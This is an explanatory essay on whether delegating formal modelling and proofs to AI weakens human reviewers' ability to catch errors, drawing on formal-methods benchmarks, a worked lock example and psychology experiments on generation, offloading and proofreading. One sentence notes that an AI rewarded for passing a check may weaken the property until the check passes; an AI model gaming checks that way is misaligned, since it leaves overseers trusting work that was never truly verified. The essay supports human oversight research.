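# Does delegating formal modelling to AI erode the reviewer's ability to find errors?

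## What a reviewer of AI-written formal work has to find

Formal methods are techniques for describing systems, programs and mathematics in languages with exact rules, so that a computer can check claims about them. A formal model is a description of a system in such a language. A specification states formally what a system, program or theorem must satisfy, and a formal proof is an argument that the specification holds, in which every step follows a fixed rule. Engineers have used these techniques on operating-system kernels, compilers and the protocols that networked computers use to coordinate.

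For decades people did formal work by hand, and the labour kept it rare. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, dates a sharp change to the AI models of late 2025, which made it possible to finish a sizeable proof in the Lean system without prior experience of it. People who work this way write less and review more. Experiments can test whether they understand the work less well than if they had written it themselves, and miss more errors as a result.

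The reviewer's ability to find errors also matters for AI safety. Scalable oversight methods aim to let people judge AI work that is too long or too hard for them to judge unaided. Such a method ultimately relies on a person, the human verifier, to judge the AI's output, so it can be no better than that person's ability to find errors with the help it provides.

### What the machine checks

The rules of the language determine what a model, specification, formal proof or piece of ordinary program code means, whatever its author intended. Unlike the rest, code often comes without a specification. A computer can then run and test the code, but there is no formal statement of its purpose to check it against, so the reviewer has to remember that purpose.

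Two kinds of tool do most of the checking. One, the model checker, takes a model and a list of properties. It starts from the initial states and applies every step the model allows until it finds no new states. If a state or a sequence of steps breaks a property, the tool prints the steps that led there. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) uses the checker for TLA+, a specification language for systems with many parts running at once, and describes two limits on its results. A result is exact for the sizes and settings the user supplied, so a result for two processes proves nothing about three. It also covers only the properties the user named, as the model defines them, and if an AI wrote the model, it wrote those definitions too.

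A proof assistant is software, such as Lean or Isabelle, that checks every step of a formal proof. In Lean, a small core program called the kernel does the final check. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, counts a proof as correct only if the kernel accepts it with no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out proofs that contain Lean's placeholder for unproved steps. It is the strictest check in general use, though the kernel could in theory contain a bug.

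A human reviewer has much less to read when a machine checks the proof. Donaldson gives the figures for CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that it translates programs faithfully. About 32,000 of its 42,000 lines are the proof, which a reader who trusts the proof assistant can skip. About 4,000 other lines define what programs in the various languages mean. The proof assistant can't help the reader check whether those definitions are right, because the theorem is about whatever they define.

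The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government agency, has based a funding call on this division of labour. Donaldson, whose project the agency funds, quotes the call's premise that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". That is right for proofs, since a wrong proof fails the check and wastes only time, but not for specifications. Donaldson points out that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the theorem statement or the definitions behind it, and urges special care before letting an AI write both the specification and the proof.

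### What it leaves to people

Engineers call the machine's part verification, which means showing that a model, program or proof satisfies its specification. The rest is validation, judging whether the model and the specification express what people meant. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm put the difference as two questions, which the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats: "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

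Mathematics has the same gap. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, illustrate it with Fermat's Last Theorem, that no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. The usual wording relies on the convention that natural numbers start at 1. If an AI starts them at 0 instead, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a solution, and the AI can produce a formally certified proof that the theorem is false. Every step of that proof is valid, but the formal statement of the theorem is a misformalisation, which means that the machine accepts it even though it does not mean what its author intended.

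*Formal Conjectures* sorts misformalisations into three kinds by their source. In the first, the informal text was accurate and explicit, but the formal version did not match it. In the second, the text was accurate but left something out, as with Fermat's zero. In the third, the text itself was not what its author intended. Contributors to the collection have fixed 291 misformalisations so far. More than four in five were of the first kind, which a close comparison of the two versions would, in principle, have exposed.

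Close comparison is evidently hard, though. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, yet a later audit of 100 published statements found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but remained reasonable problems. Four were impossible to prove as written, which people tend to discover when they try. The other three were weaker than the intended claims, which is more worrying because someone could prove the weaker claim and believe they had proved the intended one. The audit doesn't measure how often AI errs, because contributors wrote the early statements by hand and most of the recent ones with AI tools, and the 100 included textbook facts and simple test cases as well as research results.

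How much a reviewer has to check depends a good deal on who wrote the formal statement and when. In 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down in finite time. Its Lean version used a statement already in *Formal Conjectures*, with only technical changes, so readers had a statement that others had vetted before any proof existed. When an AI supplies the statement and proof together, nobody has vetted the statement beforehand, and experiments show that people often misjudge what a formal specification means.

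### A worked example: the lock

Suppose an engineer asks an AI for a model of two processes, numbered 1 and 2, that share a lock. A process is a program in the course of running, and the lock is there to stop both from using the same thing, such as a file, at the same moment. The AI's model has a variable called *turn* and three rules:

1. At the start *turn* = 0 and both processes are outside.
2. Process *i* may enter only when *turn* = *i*.
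3. When a process leaves, *turn* becomes the number of the other process. Nothing else changes *turn*.

The engineer's specification is that the two processes are never inside together. The model checker explores every reachable state and confirms it.

The verdict that the two processes are never inside together is correct, but the model is useless because neither process can ever enter. Both are blocked while *turn* is 0, and *turn* starts at 0 and changes only when a process leaves. Each rule looks sensible alone, and 0 is an ordinary starting value in programming. The error is easy to miss when reading line by line because it lies in how the first rule combines with the other two.

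The engineer can expose this error with a simple test, which is to submit the opposite of what they hope for, the claim that no process is ever inside. In a sound model, the claim fails at once and the checker prints the steps by which a process enters. Here the checker confirms the claim, so the engineer knows that something is wrong. If *turn* starts at 1 instead, the claim fails after a single step, and the model cycles through four states as process 1 enters and leaves, then process 2 enters and leaves.

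Lamport (1998), in *Proving Possibility Properties*, explains why it is useful to prove that something can happen in a model. An engineer already knows that a user can press a key on a keyboard, but proving that the key-press can happen in the model is a "sanity check on our model". The newsletter Computer Things, in *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020), makes a related point, that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property (a requirement that something bad never happens).

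Standard tools give some protection. The TLA+ checker looks by default for deadlock, a state from which no further step is possible, so it would flag the bare lock model. It would not flag a model in which each process also has something to do outside the lock, as real programs do, because some step is then always available. A property is vacuous when it holds only because the situation it concerns never arises. The standard example, from *How Vacuous is Vacuous?*, is a rule that every request gets an acknowledgement, in a system that never sends a request. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now routinely test for vacuity after a property passes.

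AI systems do make this kind of mistake. Bisharat and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write TLA+ models from 100 descriptions of systems. Of the 300 resulting models, thirty passed the checker. Nine of these never left their starting state, although the human-written originals all did. Another nine were checked only against a type invariant, a property such as "*turn* is always a whole number", which rules out no behaviour of interest. The other twelve passes had some substance. Newer AI models have since overtaken the three tested, so the proportions are probably out of date. The researchers found the empty passes with an automatic screen, which suggests that reviewers don't need to look for them by eye.

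Such a screen misses other errors. In the repaired lock, with *turn* starting at 1, both processes can get in, they are never inside together, and the model keeps running. But the processes must alternate, so if process 1 no longer needs the file and never enters again, process 2 can enter at most once more and then waits forever. Whether that matters depends on what the engineer wanted, which is not in the model. *Specula* (2026) lists similar faults in AI-written models of real software: steps the software cannot take, simplified concurrency, and sections that follow a familiar model from the training data instead of the actual program. An AI rewarded for passing a check may also weaken the property until the check passes. To find these errors, a reviewer has to know the system and compare the model with it.

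### Three ways delegation could weaken review

Handing the writing to an AI could make a reviewer worse at this in three ways.

The reviewer may understand a particular artefact less well than if they had written it. An engineer who writes the lock model has to choose a starting value for *turn*, and may notice then that 0 lets nobody in, while one who reads the finished model doesn't have to make that choice. Researchers can test for this effect, possibly in a single session, by randomly assigning people to write or read a piece of work and then questioning them about it.

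The reviewer's general skill may fade, or never form. A person who has not built a model for a year may no longer think to ask whether anyone can get in, whatever the model. To show this, a study has to run for weeks or months and test reviewers on new material without the AI. Donaldson suspects that turning to an AI at every difficulty speeds up short-term progress "to the detriment of long-term understanding", because learning often comes from being lost for a while. This is only a hunch, as Donaldson says.

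A reviewer may also know the artefact well and have the necessary skills, but look less carefully because the AI is usually right or the checker has already reported success. Tests of knowledge would not detect this, so researchers need to record what reviewers do during the review, such as how long they spend, which parts they open and whether they run their own checks. They also need experiments that vary how reliable the AI has been while keeping the material the same.

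A finding that reviewers of AI work miss more errors fits all of these explanations, so a manager could not tell from it alone whether to ask staff to write more of each model themselves, schedule practice without AI, or change how reviews are run. Delegation could also improve review, since it can leave more time for checking, and someone who did not write a model may notice an assumption that its writer would have overlooked.

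### Measuring review

Two rates describe how well a reviewer tells errors from sound work. The hit rate is the share of real errors that the reviewer marks. The false alarm rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer marks as errors. Computing either rate requires knowing where the errors are, so experimenters often plant them deliberately. These are called seeded errors.

A hit rate means little without a false-alarm rate, since a reviewer who marks every statement as unfaithful scores 100 per cent. Of the 100 audited statements from *Formal Conjectures*, 14 are known to be unfaithful. A reviewer who caught half of these and wrongly marked one in ten of the other 86 would mark about 16 statements, some nine of them sound, and miss seven misformalisations. A study that reports more hits after a change in procedure also has to show that false alarms did not rise, because the reviewers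 may simply have become more suspicious.

In *Two-component model of security inspection*, Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger had 416 airport security screeners judge 40 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a bomb. Among the 334 screeners who had not taken a special computer training course, those with higher hit rates also tended to have higher false alarm rates (a correlation of 0.67), so much of the apparent difference in skill may have been a difference in how readily they objected to a bag. The 82 screeners who had taken the course did not show this pattern.

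The same study divides inspection into search and decision. A screener can fail to find the suspicious object, or can find it and take it for something harmless. Applied to review, the division gives a formula:

chance that an error is caught = chance that its place is examined × chance that it is recognised when examined

A reviewer who examines 90 per cent of the places where errors lie and recognises half of the errors there catches 45 per cent of all the errors. Another who examines half of those places and recognises 90 per cent of the errors there catches the same share, but the first reviewer needs more knowledge, while the second needs to look at more of the work. Carelessness makes a reviewer less likely to examine the place where an error lies. Weak understanding and faded skill mostly make the reviewer less likely to recognise the error once there, but they can also make the reviewer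 less likely to look there, because someone who understands a model knows which parts to suspect.

The formula fits formal work less well than it fits luggage, because a bomb is in one spot in the bag. The error in the lock model comes from the combination of the starting value and the rules about *turn*, so a reviewer can look at each line for a full minute without examining how they interact. When a specification leaves out a requirement, there is no line to look at, and the reviewer can check for the omission only by thinking of the requirement independently.

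## Laboratory experiments on generating, reading and offloading

Psychologists have long had people produce some material and read other material, then tested which they remember better. The results bear on the first way that delegation might weaken review, by leaving the reviewer with a poorer understanding of the particular artefact. These experiments measure memory and learning, not error detection, and most use material far simpler than a formal model.

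### The generation effect

The generation effect is the finding that people remember material they produced better than material they read. Slamecka and Graf (1978) established it in *The Generation Effect*. In their first experiment, 24 students at the University of Toronto worked through 100 cards. Students in the generating group saw one word and the first letter of another, and knew the rule that connected the two words. Given the rule "synonym" and the card "rapid–f", a student would say "fast". Students in the reading group saw "rapid–fast" and read both words aloud. All the students then tried to pick the second word of each pair from a set of three.

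The students who had generated the words recognised more of them and felt more confident in their correct choices. The advantage was much the same for synonyms, opposites, rhymes and two other rules. It did not depend on whether students set their own pace or had four seconds for each card.

The rule and the first letter left so little choice that both groups ended up with the same words. Otherwise, the generating group might have done better just because they chose words they found easy to remember. A comparison between engineers who write a model and engineers who read an AI's model has the same weakness unless both groups end up with the same model.

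Slamecka and Graf also found, in an experiment with rhyming pairs, that students recognised words they had produced better than words they had read, but were no better at recognising the cue words they had used to produce them. If this carries over to formal work, an engineer who writes a model's rules and lets an AI supply the definitions may get the memory benefit only for the rules.

Many later studies repeated the comparison. A meta-analysis by Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues (2007), also called *The generation effect*, combined 445 results from 86 studies and found that generating had an average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations, so a typical person who generated the material would outscore about 66 per cent of those who read it. *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2020) drew on 310 experiments, in which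 people remembered about 58 per cent of what they generated and 48 per cent of what they read. Experiments with more participants found smaller advantages, but the researchers still estimated a gain of 8 percentage points for an indefinitely large sample, so selective publication is unlikely to account for the effect.

The evidence does not support the idea that generating helps because it takes more effort. In studies that compared easy and hard generation tasks, McCurdy and colleagues found gains of 18 and 17 points, which is no real difference. Attention may explain some of the advantage, but not all of it. People who do both tasks may concentrate on the items they generate and neglect the ones they read, and the advantage shrank from 14 points to 7 when different people did the generating and the reading. An engineer who writes half of a model and delegates the rest may likewise pay less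 attention to the AI's half.

Generating helped people remember words and numbers but not meaningless strings of letters, which suggests that meaning matters. It also helped them remember where an item had appeared and whether they had produced it themselves, while reading helped them more with visual details such as the colour of the type. Most of these results fit the theory that producing an item strengthens both the memory of the item and its links to other things, and that the benefit appears only on tests that draw on what the task strengthened.

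People also remember more of what they generate when the task constrains their answer less. McCurdy and colleagues sorted the tasks by how tightly they did this. People remembered 64 per cent of the words they had produced from only a cue word, and 53 per cent when they also had a rule and part of the answer, as in Slamecka and Graf's experiments. Filling gaps in an AI's draft leaves much less freedom than writing a model from scratch, so it may preserve only part of the benefit of writing. Some of the difference in recall could be spurious, though, because people with a free choice may pick words they would have remembered anyway.

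### Whole texts

Word pairs are very different from a specification, but generating also has an advantage over reading with connected texts. In *Text Generation Benefits Learning*, Schindler and Richter (2023) examined 20 studies with 3,551 participants. The generating group typically filled in missing letters or put scrambled sentences back in order, while the reading group saw the same text intact. Generating gave an advantage of 0.41 standard deviations, almost the same as for words. People usually take longer to reconstruct a text than to read it, but this does not explain the advantage, which was no smaller in studies that limited everyone's time.

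Several of the detailed results make this average a poor guide to formal work. The advantage was only 0.05 for texts of more than 900 words, and many specifications are longer than that. It also depended on the test. It was 0.60 when people had to write down whatever they remembered, 0.27 when they were given a cue, and 0.03 on other tasks, such as judging whether a statement about the text was true. Judging statements is the closest of these to review, but only five of the 129 results came from such tasks, so the 0.03 figure is uncertain.

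Schindler and Richter also separated memory for what a text states from the ability to work out what follows from it. The advantage of generating was 0.42 for memory and 0.21 for working out what follows, but the second estimate was based on six results and was too uncertain to rule out zero. A reviewer can find the error in the lock model only by working out what its rules imply together, and there is little evidence that generating a text helps people do that.

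The average may be too high. Studies up to 2000 found an advantage of 0.63, while later studies found one of 0.28. Correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects also lowers the overall figure to 0.28, although another check found no sign that researchers had published only their successes.

The kind of generating mattered most for texts that explain something. Readers who reordered the sentences gained 0.77, and readers who filled in missing letters gained 0.23. Schindler and Richter argue that explanatory prose already draws attention to single facts, so a task helps more if it makes readers connect them. Stories already lead readers to make connections, and for stories, filling in letters helped at least as much as reordering sentences. By this reasoning, an engineer would gain little from retyping an AI's model line by line, and more from working out the order in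 which its steps can happen.

Even where generating improves memory, the link to error detection is an inference. A reviewer has the model on the screen and can look up the starting value of *turn* without remembering it. Memory helps when the reviewer has to connect distant parts of the model or recall a requirement that appears nowhere in the text. Separate experiments would need to test whether knowing a text well makes its errors harder to see, as people tend to fear when they proofread their own writing, and whether memory for one's own code works like memory for word pairs.

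### When studying a solution teaches more

Novices who study problems with full solutions often do better on later tests than novices who try to solve the problems without guidance. This worked example effect seems to contradict the generation effect. In *The worked example effect, the generation effect, and element interactivity*, Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller (2015) proposed that each effect holds for a different kind of material.

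Element interactivity is the number of parts that a person must hold in mind at once to understand something. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* (Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of learning the word for "cat" in a foreign language, which has a count of one because the learner doesn't have to think about any other word. Solving 2*x* + 5 = 3 involves a dozen or more connected parts for a beginner, who has to consider the symbols and their relations together. A long vocabulary list may be harder to learn than the equation, but its element interactivity is still low because each word can be learned separately.

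The count also depends on the person. Someone who has solved many such equations recognises the whole equation as a familiar pattern, so it counts as a single element for them. Similarly, a newcomer to the lock model has to keep all three of its rules in mind together, while an experienced modeller may recognise at a glance a variable that nothing can change.

Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller tested their proposal on students learning geometry. The simple material was a set of formulae, and the complex material was problems that required using them. Novices learned the formulae better by generating them, but learned to solve the problems better by studying worked solutions. In a second experiment, with more expert students, generating was better for both kinds of material.

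*Relations between the worked example and generation effects* (2016) reports their next experiment, in which high school students learned trigonometry. The researchers varied the amount of guidance, the complexity of the material and the students' prior knowledge. On a test straight after the lesson, novices did better with full guidance, while more knowledgeable students did better by generating. On a delayed test, the earlier pattern returned. Novices had gained from generating simple material and from studying worked solutions to complex material, while more knowledgeable students had gained from generating both. An experiment that tests people only at the end of the session could therefore miss part of what generating does for novices.

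Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues explain the results by the limits of working memory, which can hold only a little of what a person is thinking about. A novice who tackles a complex problem alone fills working memory with possible moves and has little room left to learn from them. A worked solution removes the need to search for moves, which leaves more room for learning. Students who know enough to treat several parts as one have room for the extra effort of generating a solution, and they gain nothing from one that explains what they already know.

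The evidence for this account is suggestive but not conclusive. Learning a formula and solving a problem differ in more than the number of interacting parts, so another difference between the tasks could have produced the reversal. The account also fits awkwardly with *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition*, in which people practised simple and difficult multiplication problems and generating the answers helped only with the difficult ones. The findings may still be compatible, because people who already know how to multiply may be closer to the knowledgeable students than to the novices. But the result does show that it is too simple to recommend generating easy material and studying hard material.

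For formal work, the account predicts that delegation affects novices and experts differently. A novice who asks an AI for a model of the lock and then studies a correct, well-explained answer should learn about as much as by struggling to write the model, and possibly more. This person would lose little understanding by delegating. An expert should learn the model better by writing it, so would lose more. The expert would probably still be the better reviewer, because the prediction is about how much understanding each of them loses, not how much they have. Expertise is also specific, so an engineer with years of TLA+ experience may be an expert in the notation but a novice about the hospital system being modelled.

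The prediction for novices depends on two conditions that teachers normally ensure. One is that the solution is correct. A textbook's worked example is correct, and its author has laid it out so that students can follow the steps. An AI's model may contain an error, and a novice who learns from it may learn the error. The experiments tested whether students could solve similar problems, which does not require them to doubt the solution they had studied.

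The other condition is that the reader studies the solution carefully. Bugg and McDaniel (2012) cite research suggesting that some readers understand a text only well enough to follow it, and don't pause to draw the inferences needed to fully understand technical writing. Such a reader could pass over the lock's starting value without asking what it does.

### Offloading mental work to a tool

Asking an AI to write a model avoids mental work, and psychologists have studied simpler ways of doing so. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) uses the term for physical actions that reduce the mental demands of a task, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder for an appointment.

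In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) measured what people gain and lose by offloading. On a tablet, 172 students copied an arrangement of 12 pictures into an empty grid. They could see either the original or their copy, but not both at once. They could memorise many pictures before switching, or offload by switching often and memorising only a few each time. For half of the students, the original took two seconds to appear whenever they asked for it, which made offloading slower.

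Students who faced no delay looked at the original 3.6 times per arrangement, against 2.3 times for those who had to wait. They also finished sooner (49 seconds against 55, excluding the enforced waits) and made no more copying errors. But in an unexpected memory test, they put 5.9 of the 12 pictures back in the right place, against 7.1 for the students who had to wait. Judging the two groups by speed and copy quality would therefore have favoured the one that remembered less.

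A second experiment, with another 172 students and arrangements of eight pictures, varied whether students knew about the memory test. Those who knew looked at the original less often and remembered about one more picture per arrangement. Easy access to the original reduced memory whether or not students expected a test. In the third experiment, Grinschgl and colleagues made some students offload as much as possible. Among these students, those who knew a memory test was coming almost completely made up for the loss. So people can learn material while offloading it, at least when they have a reason to. But in one of Slamecka and Graf's experiments, with only 12 students, warning of a test made no difference to the results.

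The copying task doesn't show that an engineer who expects questions about an AI's model will understand it as well as if they had written it. However often the students looked back, they still had to place every picture themselves, but an engineer who delegates a model doesn't have to work on any part of it. The students also knew they would be tested on where the pictures went, while a reviewer doesn't know in advance what the error will be.

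Offloading can also help people with other work. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2023) had people do a second mental task alongside the copying. When people could access the original quickly, they offloaded more and did better on the second task. This supports the argument that delegating the writing can free a reviewer's attention for checking, though this helps only if the reviewer uses that attention to check.

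*Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* reports an offloading experiment that comes close to testing error detection. Participants saved information externally, and the experimenters then inserted an extra item. Participants rarely noticed the insertion, and often they later remembered the item as part of the original information. To spot the addition, a person needs some independent memory of what the store should contain. A reviewer is in a similar position when an AI adds an unrequested assumption to a specification. If the reviewer relies on the specification itself as the record of what people wanted, the added assumption looks like all the others. The comparison is limited because the participants had no particular reason to suspect tampering, whereas a reviewer's job is to look for faults.

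### Readers who closed the gap

The memory advantage of generating words over reading them can disappear. DeWinstanley and Bjork (2004), in *Processing strategies and the generation effect*, gave people a text in which they read some key words and completed others from fragments. On a later test, people remembered the completed words better. They then studied a second text of the same kind, and the advantage was gone. The researchers concluded that people who had experienced the advantage of generating changed how they read.

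In *Improving encoding strategies as a function of test knowledge and experience*, Storm, Hickman and Bjork (2016) repeated the experiment and found a different reason. Students saw a psychology text one sentence at a time, with a key word in red that was either intact or missing some letters. They were then shown the sentences without the key words and had to recall them. After the first text, students recalled 45 per cent of the words they had completed and 26 per cent of those they had read. After the second, they recalled 58 and 54 per cent. The gap narrowed because they became much better at remembering the words they read, not because they became worse at remembering the words they completed.

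Other students took no test after the first text. Some read an explanation of why generating helps, and others thought about the question themselves. On the second text, both groups still remembered the completed words better, by 9 and 13 points. This suggests advice alone is not enough, but the difference between these groups and the tested group was not statistically reliable.

In a further experiment, Storm and colleagues gave half of the students easy words to read and hard words to complete in the first text, so that they would remember the words they read better than those they completed. If people change how they read only after seeing that they remember completed words better, these students should not have improved. Yet on the second text they remembered 59 per cent of the words they read and 61 per cent of those they completed. Taking the test seems to have helped, by showing them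 that they needed to connect each word with the sentence around it. But a test may not be enough by itself, since deWinstanley and Bjork found that the gap between read and completed words remained when people had only read, or only completed, the key words of the first text.

A reviewer could do a comparable exercise by writing part of one model, reading the rest, and answering questions about all of it before reviewing the next. For the lock, the questions might be which process can enter first and what happens to process 2 if process 1 never returns. These questions would direct attention to how the rules combine, much as the test led students to the surrounding sentence. But the students answered the same kind of question both times, with little or no delay between the texts, and nobody in these experiments had to find a kind of fault that the earlier test had not prepared them for.

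## Experiments on finding errors in one's own work and in other people's

People often ask someone else to check their writing, on the theory that authors are poor reviewers of their own work. An author knows what the text should say, and may see that instead of what is on the page. An author who made an error because of a wrong belief will probably still hold that belief when rereading. If the theory is right, handing the writing to an AI should improve review, because the reviewer is no longer the author. But the reviewer then also lacks whatever knowledge of the text comes from writing it.

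### Proofreading

Psychologists tested the theory in 1993 with students who spent 30 minutes writing an essay about student life. Twenty minutes later, some students proofread their own essays. Others proofread someone else's essay, either after studying a correct copy or without having seen it before. A typical error was "student like" for "student life". The students who had studied a correct copy did best. Those who proofread their own essays did worst, finding fewer errors than students who had never seen the essay before.

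When students waited two weeks before proofreading, they were no worse at finding errors in their own essays than in other people's. The psychologists concluded that writers miss errors in a fresh essay because they are extremely familiar with it, and that having written it probably makes no difference in itself.

Later results give the theory little support. A near replication in 2022 recorded people's eye movements as they proofread and found no disadvantage for authors. In a further experiment, the researchers had people study their own text to make it overfamiliar. These people proofread it slightly worse, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

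In a 2009 experiment, contrary to the 1993 result, people found more errors in a passage they had written than in one by someone else. A computer program had made the errors by changing short grammatical words into other real words, which a spell-checker would have missed. People apparently did better on their own passage because a changed word stands out in a text one knows well. Changing the look of the text seemed to weaken this advantage, which counts against the common tip to proofread in a different typeface. *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?* reports a similar result for a simpler task, in which 36 participants searched for a particular letter and overlooked it less often in their own essay than in a stranger's.

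Knowing a text written by someone else also usually helps people find errors in it. In 1983, Levy's *Proofreading familiar text* found that people saw visual errors better in passages they already knew. Levy and Begin then removed a possible flaw in the design and again found that people detected errors faster and more accurately in familiar texts. The readers were still processing both the look and the meaning of the words, so they had not gained speed by skimming.

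The results are mixed, as Harris and Perfetti (2016) point out in *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*. In one set of experiments, people found fewer errors as a text became more familiar, possibly because they had studied whole essays but proofread only separate sentences from them. In another, people who had typed out a passage later noticed more misspellings in it, but people who had used its information to write their own essay did not.

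Harris and Perfetti's own experiments suggest how knowing a text could make its errors harder to find. Students proofread a 14-page biography of Al Gore that contained 40 misspelled words. Some students saw a given misspelling where the word was predictable ("solar sistem"), while others saw it where the word was unpredictable ("cosmos sistem"). Students missed more of the errors in predictable words, presumably because readers rely less on the print when they already know what is coming. Authors can predict nearly every word of a draft they have just written, so the effect could be strong for them, though the experiment did not test authors.

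Two features of this research limit how far it applies to formal work. First, the errors were mostly wrong letters or words, which a reader can spot without considering whether the text is true. Second, where familiarity helped, people had usually seen a correct version of the text first, so they could notice where the text differed from what they remembered. A person reviewing an AI's model has no correct version to remember. If the first version they read contains an error, rereading it makes the error familiar too.

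### Slips and misconceptions

Planted typing errors resemble only some of the errors authors make. The psychologist James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, separates failures to carry out a plan from failures in the plan. A doctor who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip. A nurse who forgets to give a dose on time has had a lapse. A junior doctor who prescribes the usual dose to a patient with kidney disease, not knowing that the disease calls for a different one, has made a mistake. The doctor carried out the plan as intended, but the plan rested on a misconception.

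All of these can occur in a formal model. Under the lock's third rule, a process that leaves sets *turn* to the other process's number. Suppose the engineer means this but types the rule so that the process sets *turn* to its own number. Process 1 can then enter repeatedly, while process 2 never can. The two processes are still never inside together, so the model checker reports success. This is a slip, and the engineer has a good chance of noticing it on rereading because the rule differs from what they had in mind.

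Now suppose the engineer believes that both processes will always want the file. They may well write a lock that makes the processes alternate, and will find nothing wrong with it on rereading, because the model matches exactly what they meant. To find the error, the engineer has to learn something new about the system, or someone who already knows it has to read the model, since knowing the text better won't help.

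Studies of people doing real work fit this distinction. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) analysed aviation incident reports. Few concerned slips, apparently because pilots catch their own slips before anything reportable happens. Most concerned lapses and mistakes, and in most of those cases air traffic control had to step in. The reports can't show how many slips pilots make, since nobody reports a slip that caused no trouble. They do suggest that an outsider is more useful for catching errors in which someone forgot to act or had the wrong intention.

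People solving problems on paper also miss many of their own errors. In *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, Allwood and Montgomery (1982) found that people working on two statistics problems caught 25 of the 56 errors they made. Instructions to check each step removed nine errors. About half of the 25 were computational errors, and people most often caught an error because a calculation had produced an extreme value. A misconception often gives no such signal. For example, a model of a lock that forces processes to alternate runs without producing anything that looks odd.

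### Judging one's own argument in disguise

Testing whether people judge reasoning differently when it is their own requires keeping the reasoning the same and changing only who appears to have written it. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, did this by deception. They gave participants five short logic problems, each with five possible answers, and asked them to choose an answer and explain it. Participants then saw every problem again, along with their own earlier answer and a different answer and explanation that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their minds.

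For four of the problems, the researchers had prepared the other explanation. For the remaining problem, they presented the participant's own answer and explanation as a stranger's, and presented a different answer as the participant's original one. This false answer was correct for participants who had been wrong, and a common wrong answer for those who had been right.

At the end, the researchers described the trick and asked participants whether they had noticed it. In the first experiment, 53 per cent of the 237 participants said yes, and in the second, 46 per cent of 174. The researchers left everyone who said yes out of the main analysis, because people who recognise their own argument are not judging it as a stranger's. This rule was strict, since only 32 per cent of those who said they had noticed in the first experiment could say which problem it was.

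The people who remained rejected their own arguments 56 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 58 per cent in the second. They rejected more of the bad ones:

| | Rejected own argument for a wrong answer | Rejected own argument for a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 66% | 41% |
| Second experiment | 69% | 43% |

The left-hand figures are hit rates and the right-hand figures are false alarm rates. When people thought their own arguments were someone else's, they rejected about two thirds of the bad ones, but also about two fifths of the good ones.

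The second experiment also recorded how critical people were as authors. They gave a quick, intuitive answer, wrote an argument for it, and could then change it. Among those who later missed the trick, 20 per cent of the people with a wrong answer changed it, as did 24 per cent of those with a right one, so writing an argument did not help them tell good answers from bad.

The hit rate rose from 20 per cent in the writing stage to 69 per cent after the swap, but much of that rise may be due to inertia rather than distance from the text. People tend to keep whatever answer they think is theirs, which meant keeping their real answer in the writing stage and rejecting it after the swap. Inertia would raise both hits and false alarms, so the gap between the two rates is better evidence for an effect of distance. That gap grew from about zero to 26 percentage points.

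Even that gap may not come from distance alone. Everyone whose own answer was wrong was also shown the correct one, presented as their own, and recognising a right answer may be easier than finding the flaw in a wrong one. Trouche and colleagues also argue that people examine arguments closely when they disagree with the conclusion and superficially when they agree with it, whoever wrote them. The swap made people disagree with the argument they were judging, but a reviewer who receives an AI's model, has no rival model in mind and hopes it is right starts without that disagreement.

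Excluding the people who noticed the trick causes another problem. In the first experiment, 64 per cent of those who had answered correctly noticed it, against 41 per cent of those who had answered wrongly. As Discover magazine observed, the people who remained may have paid less attention to the problems and to their own answers. The result is therefore weaker evidence about careful experts than about the people Trouche and colleagues recruited online for 70 cents each.

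### Different authors, same errors

An independent reviewer can correct an author's misconception only if the reviewer doesn't share it. Software engineers once hoped that having people work independently would more or less guarantee this. In N-version programming, several people write a program from the same specification without consulting one another, and a system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If each of two programs fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million.

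*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one carefully tested specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After every program had passed 200 trial cases, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared their results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

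Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the others succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Roughly half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Faults confined to one program were typically slips, such as writing *y[i]* instead of *y[j]*, while the shared faults tended to be subtler. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is sound in pure mathematics but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Several programmers checked whether three points lay on a line by testing whether the angle at one of them was zero, and forgot that the points are also on a line if the angle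 is 180 degrees. Nothing in the specification led the programmers to either error.

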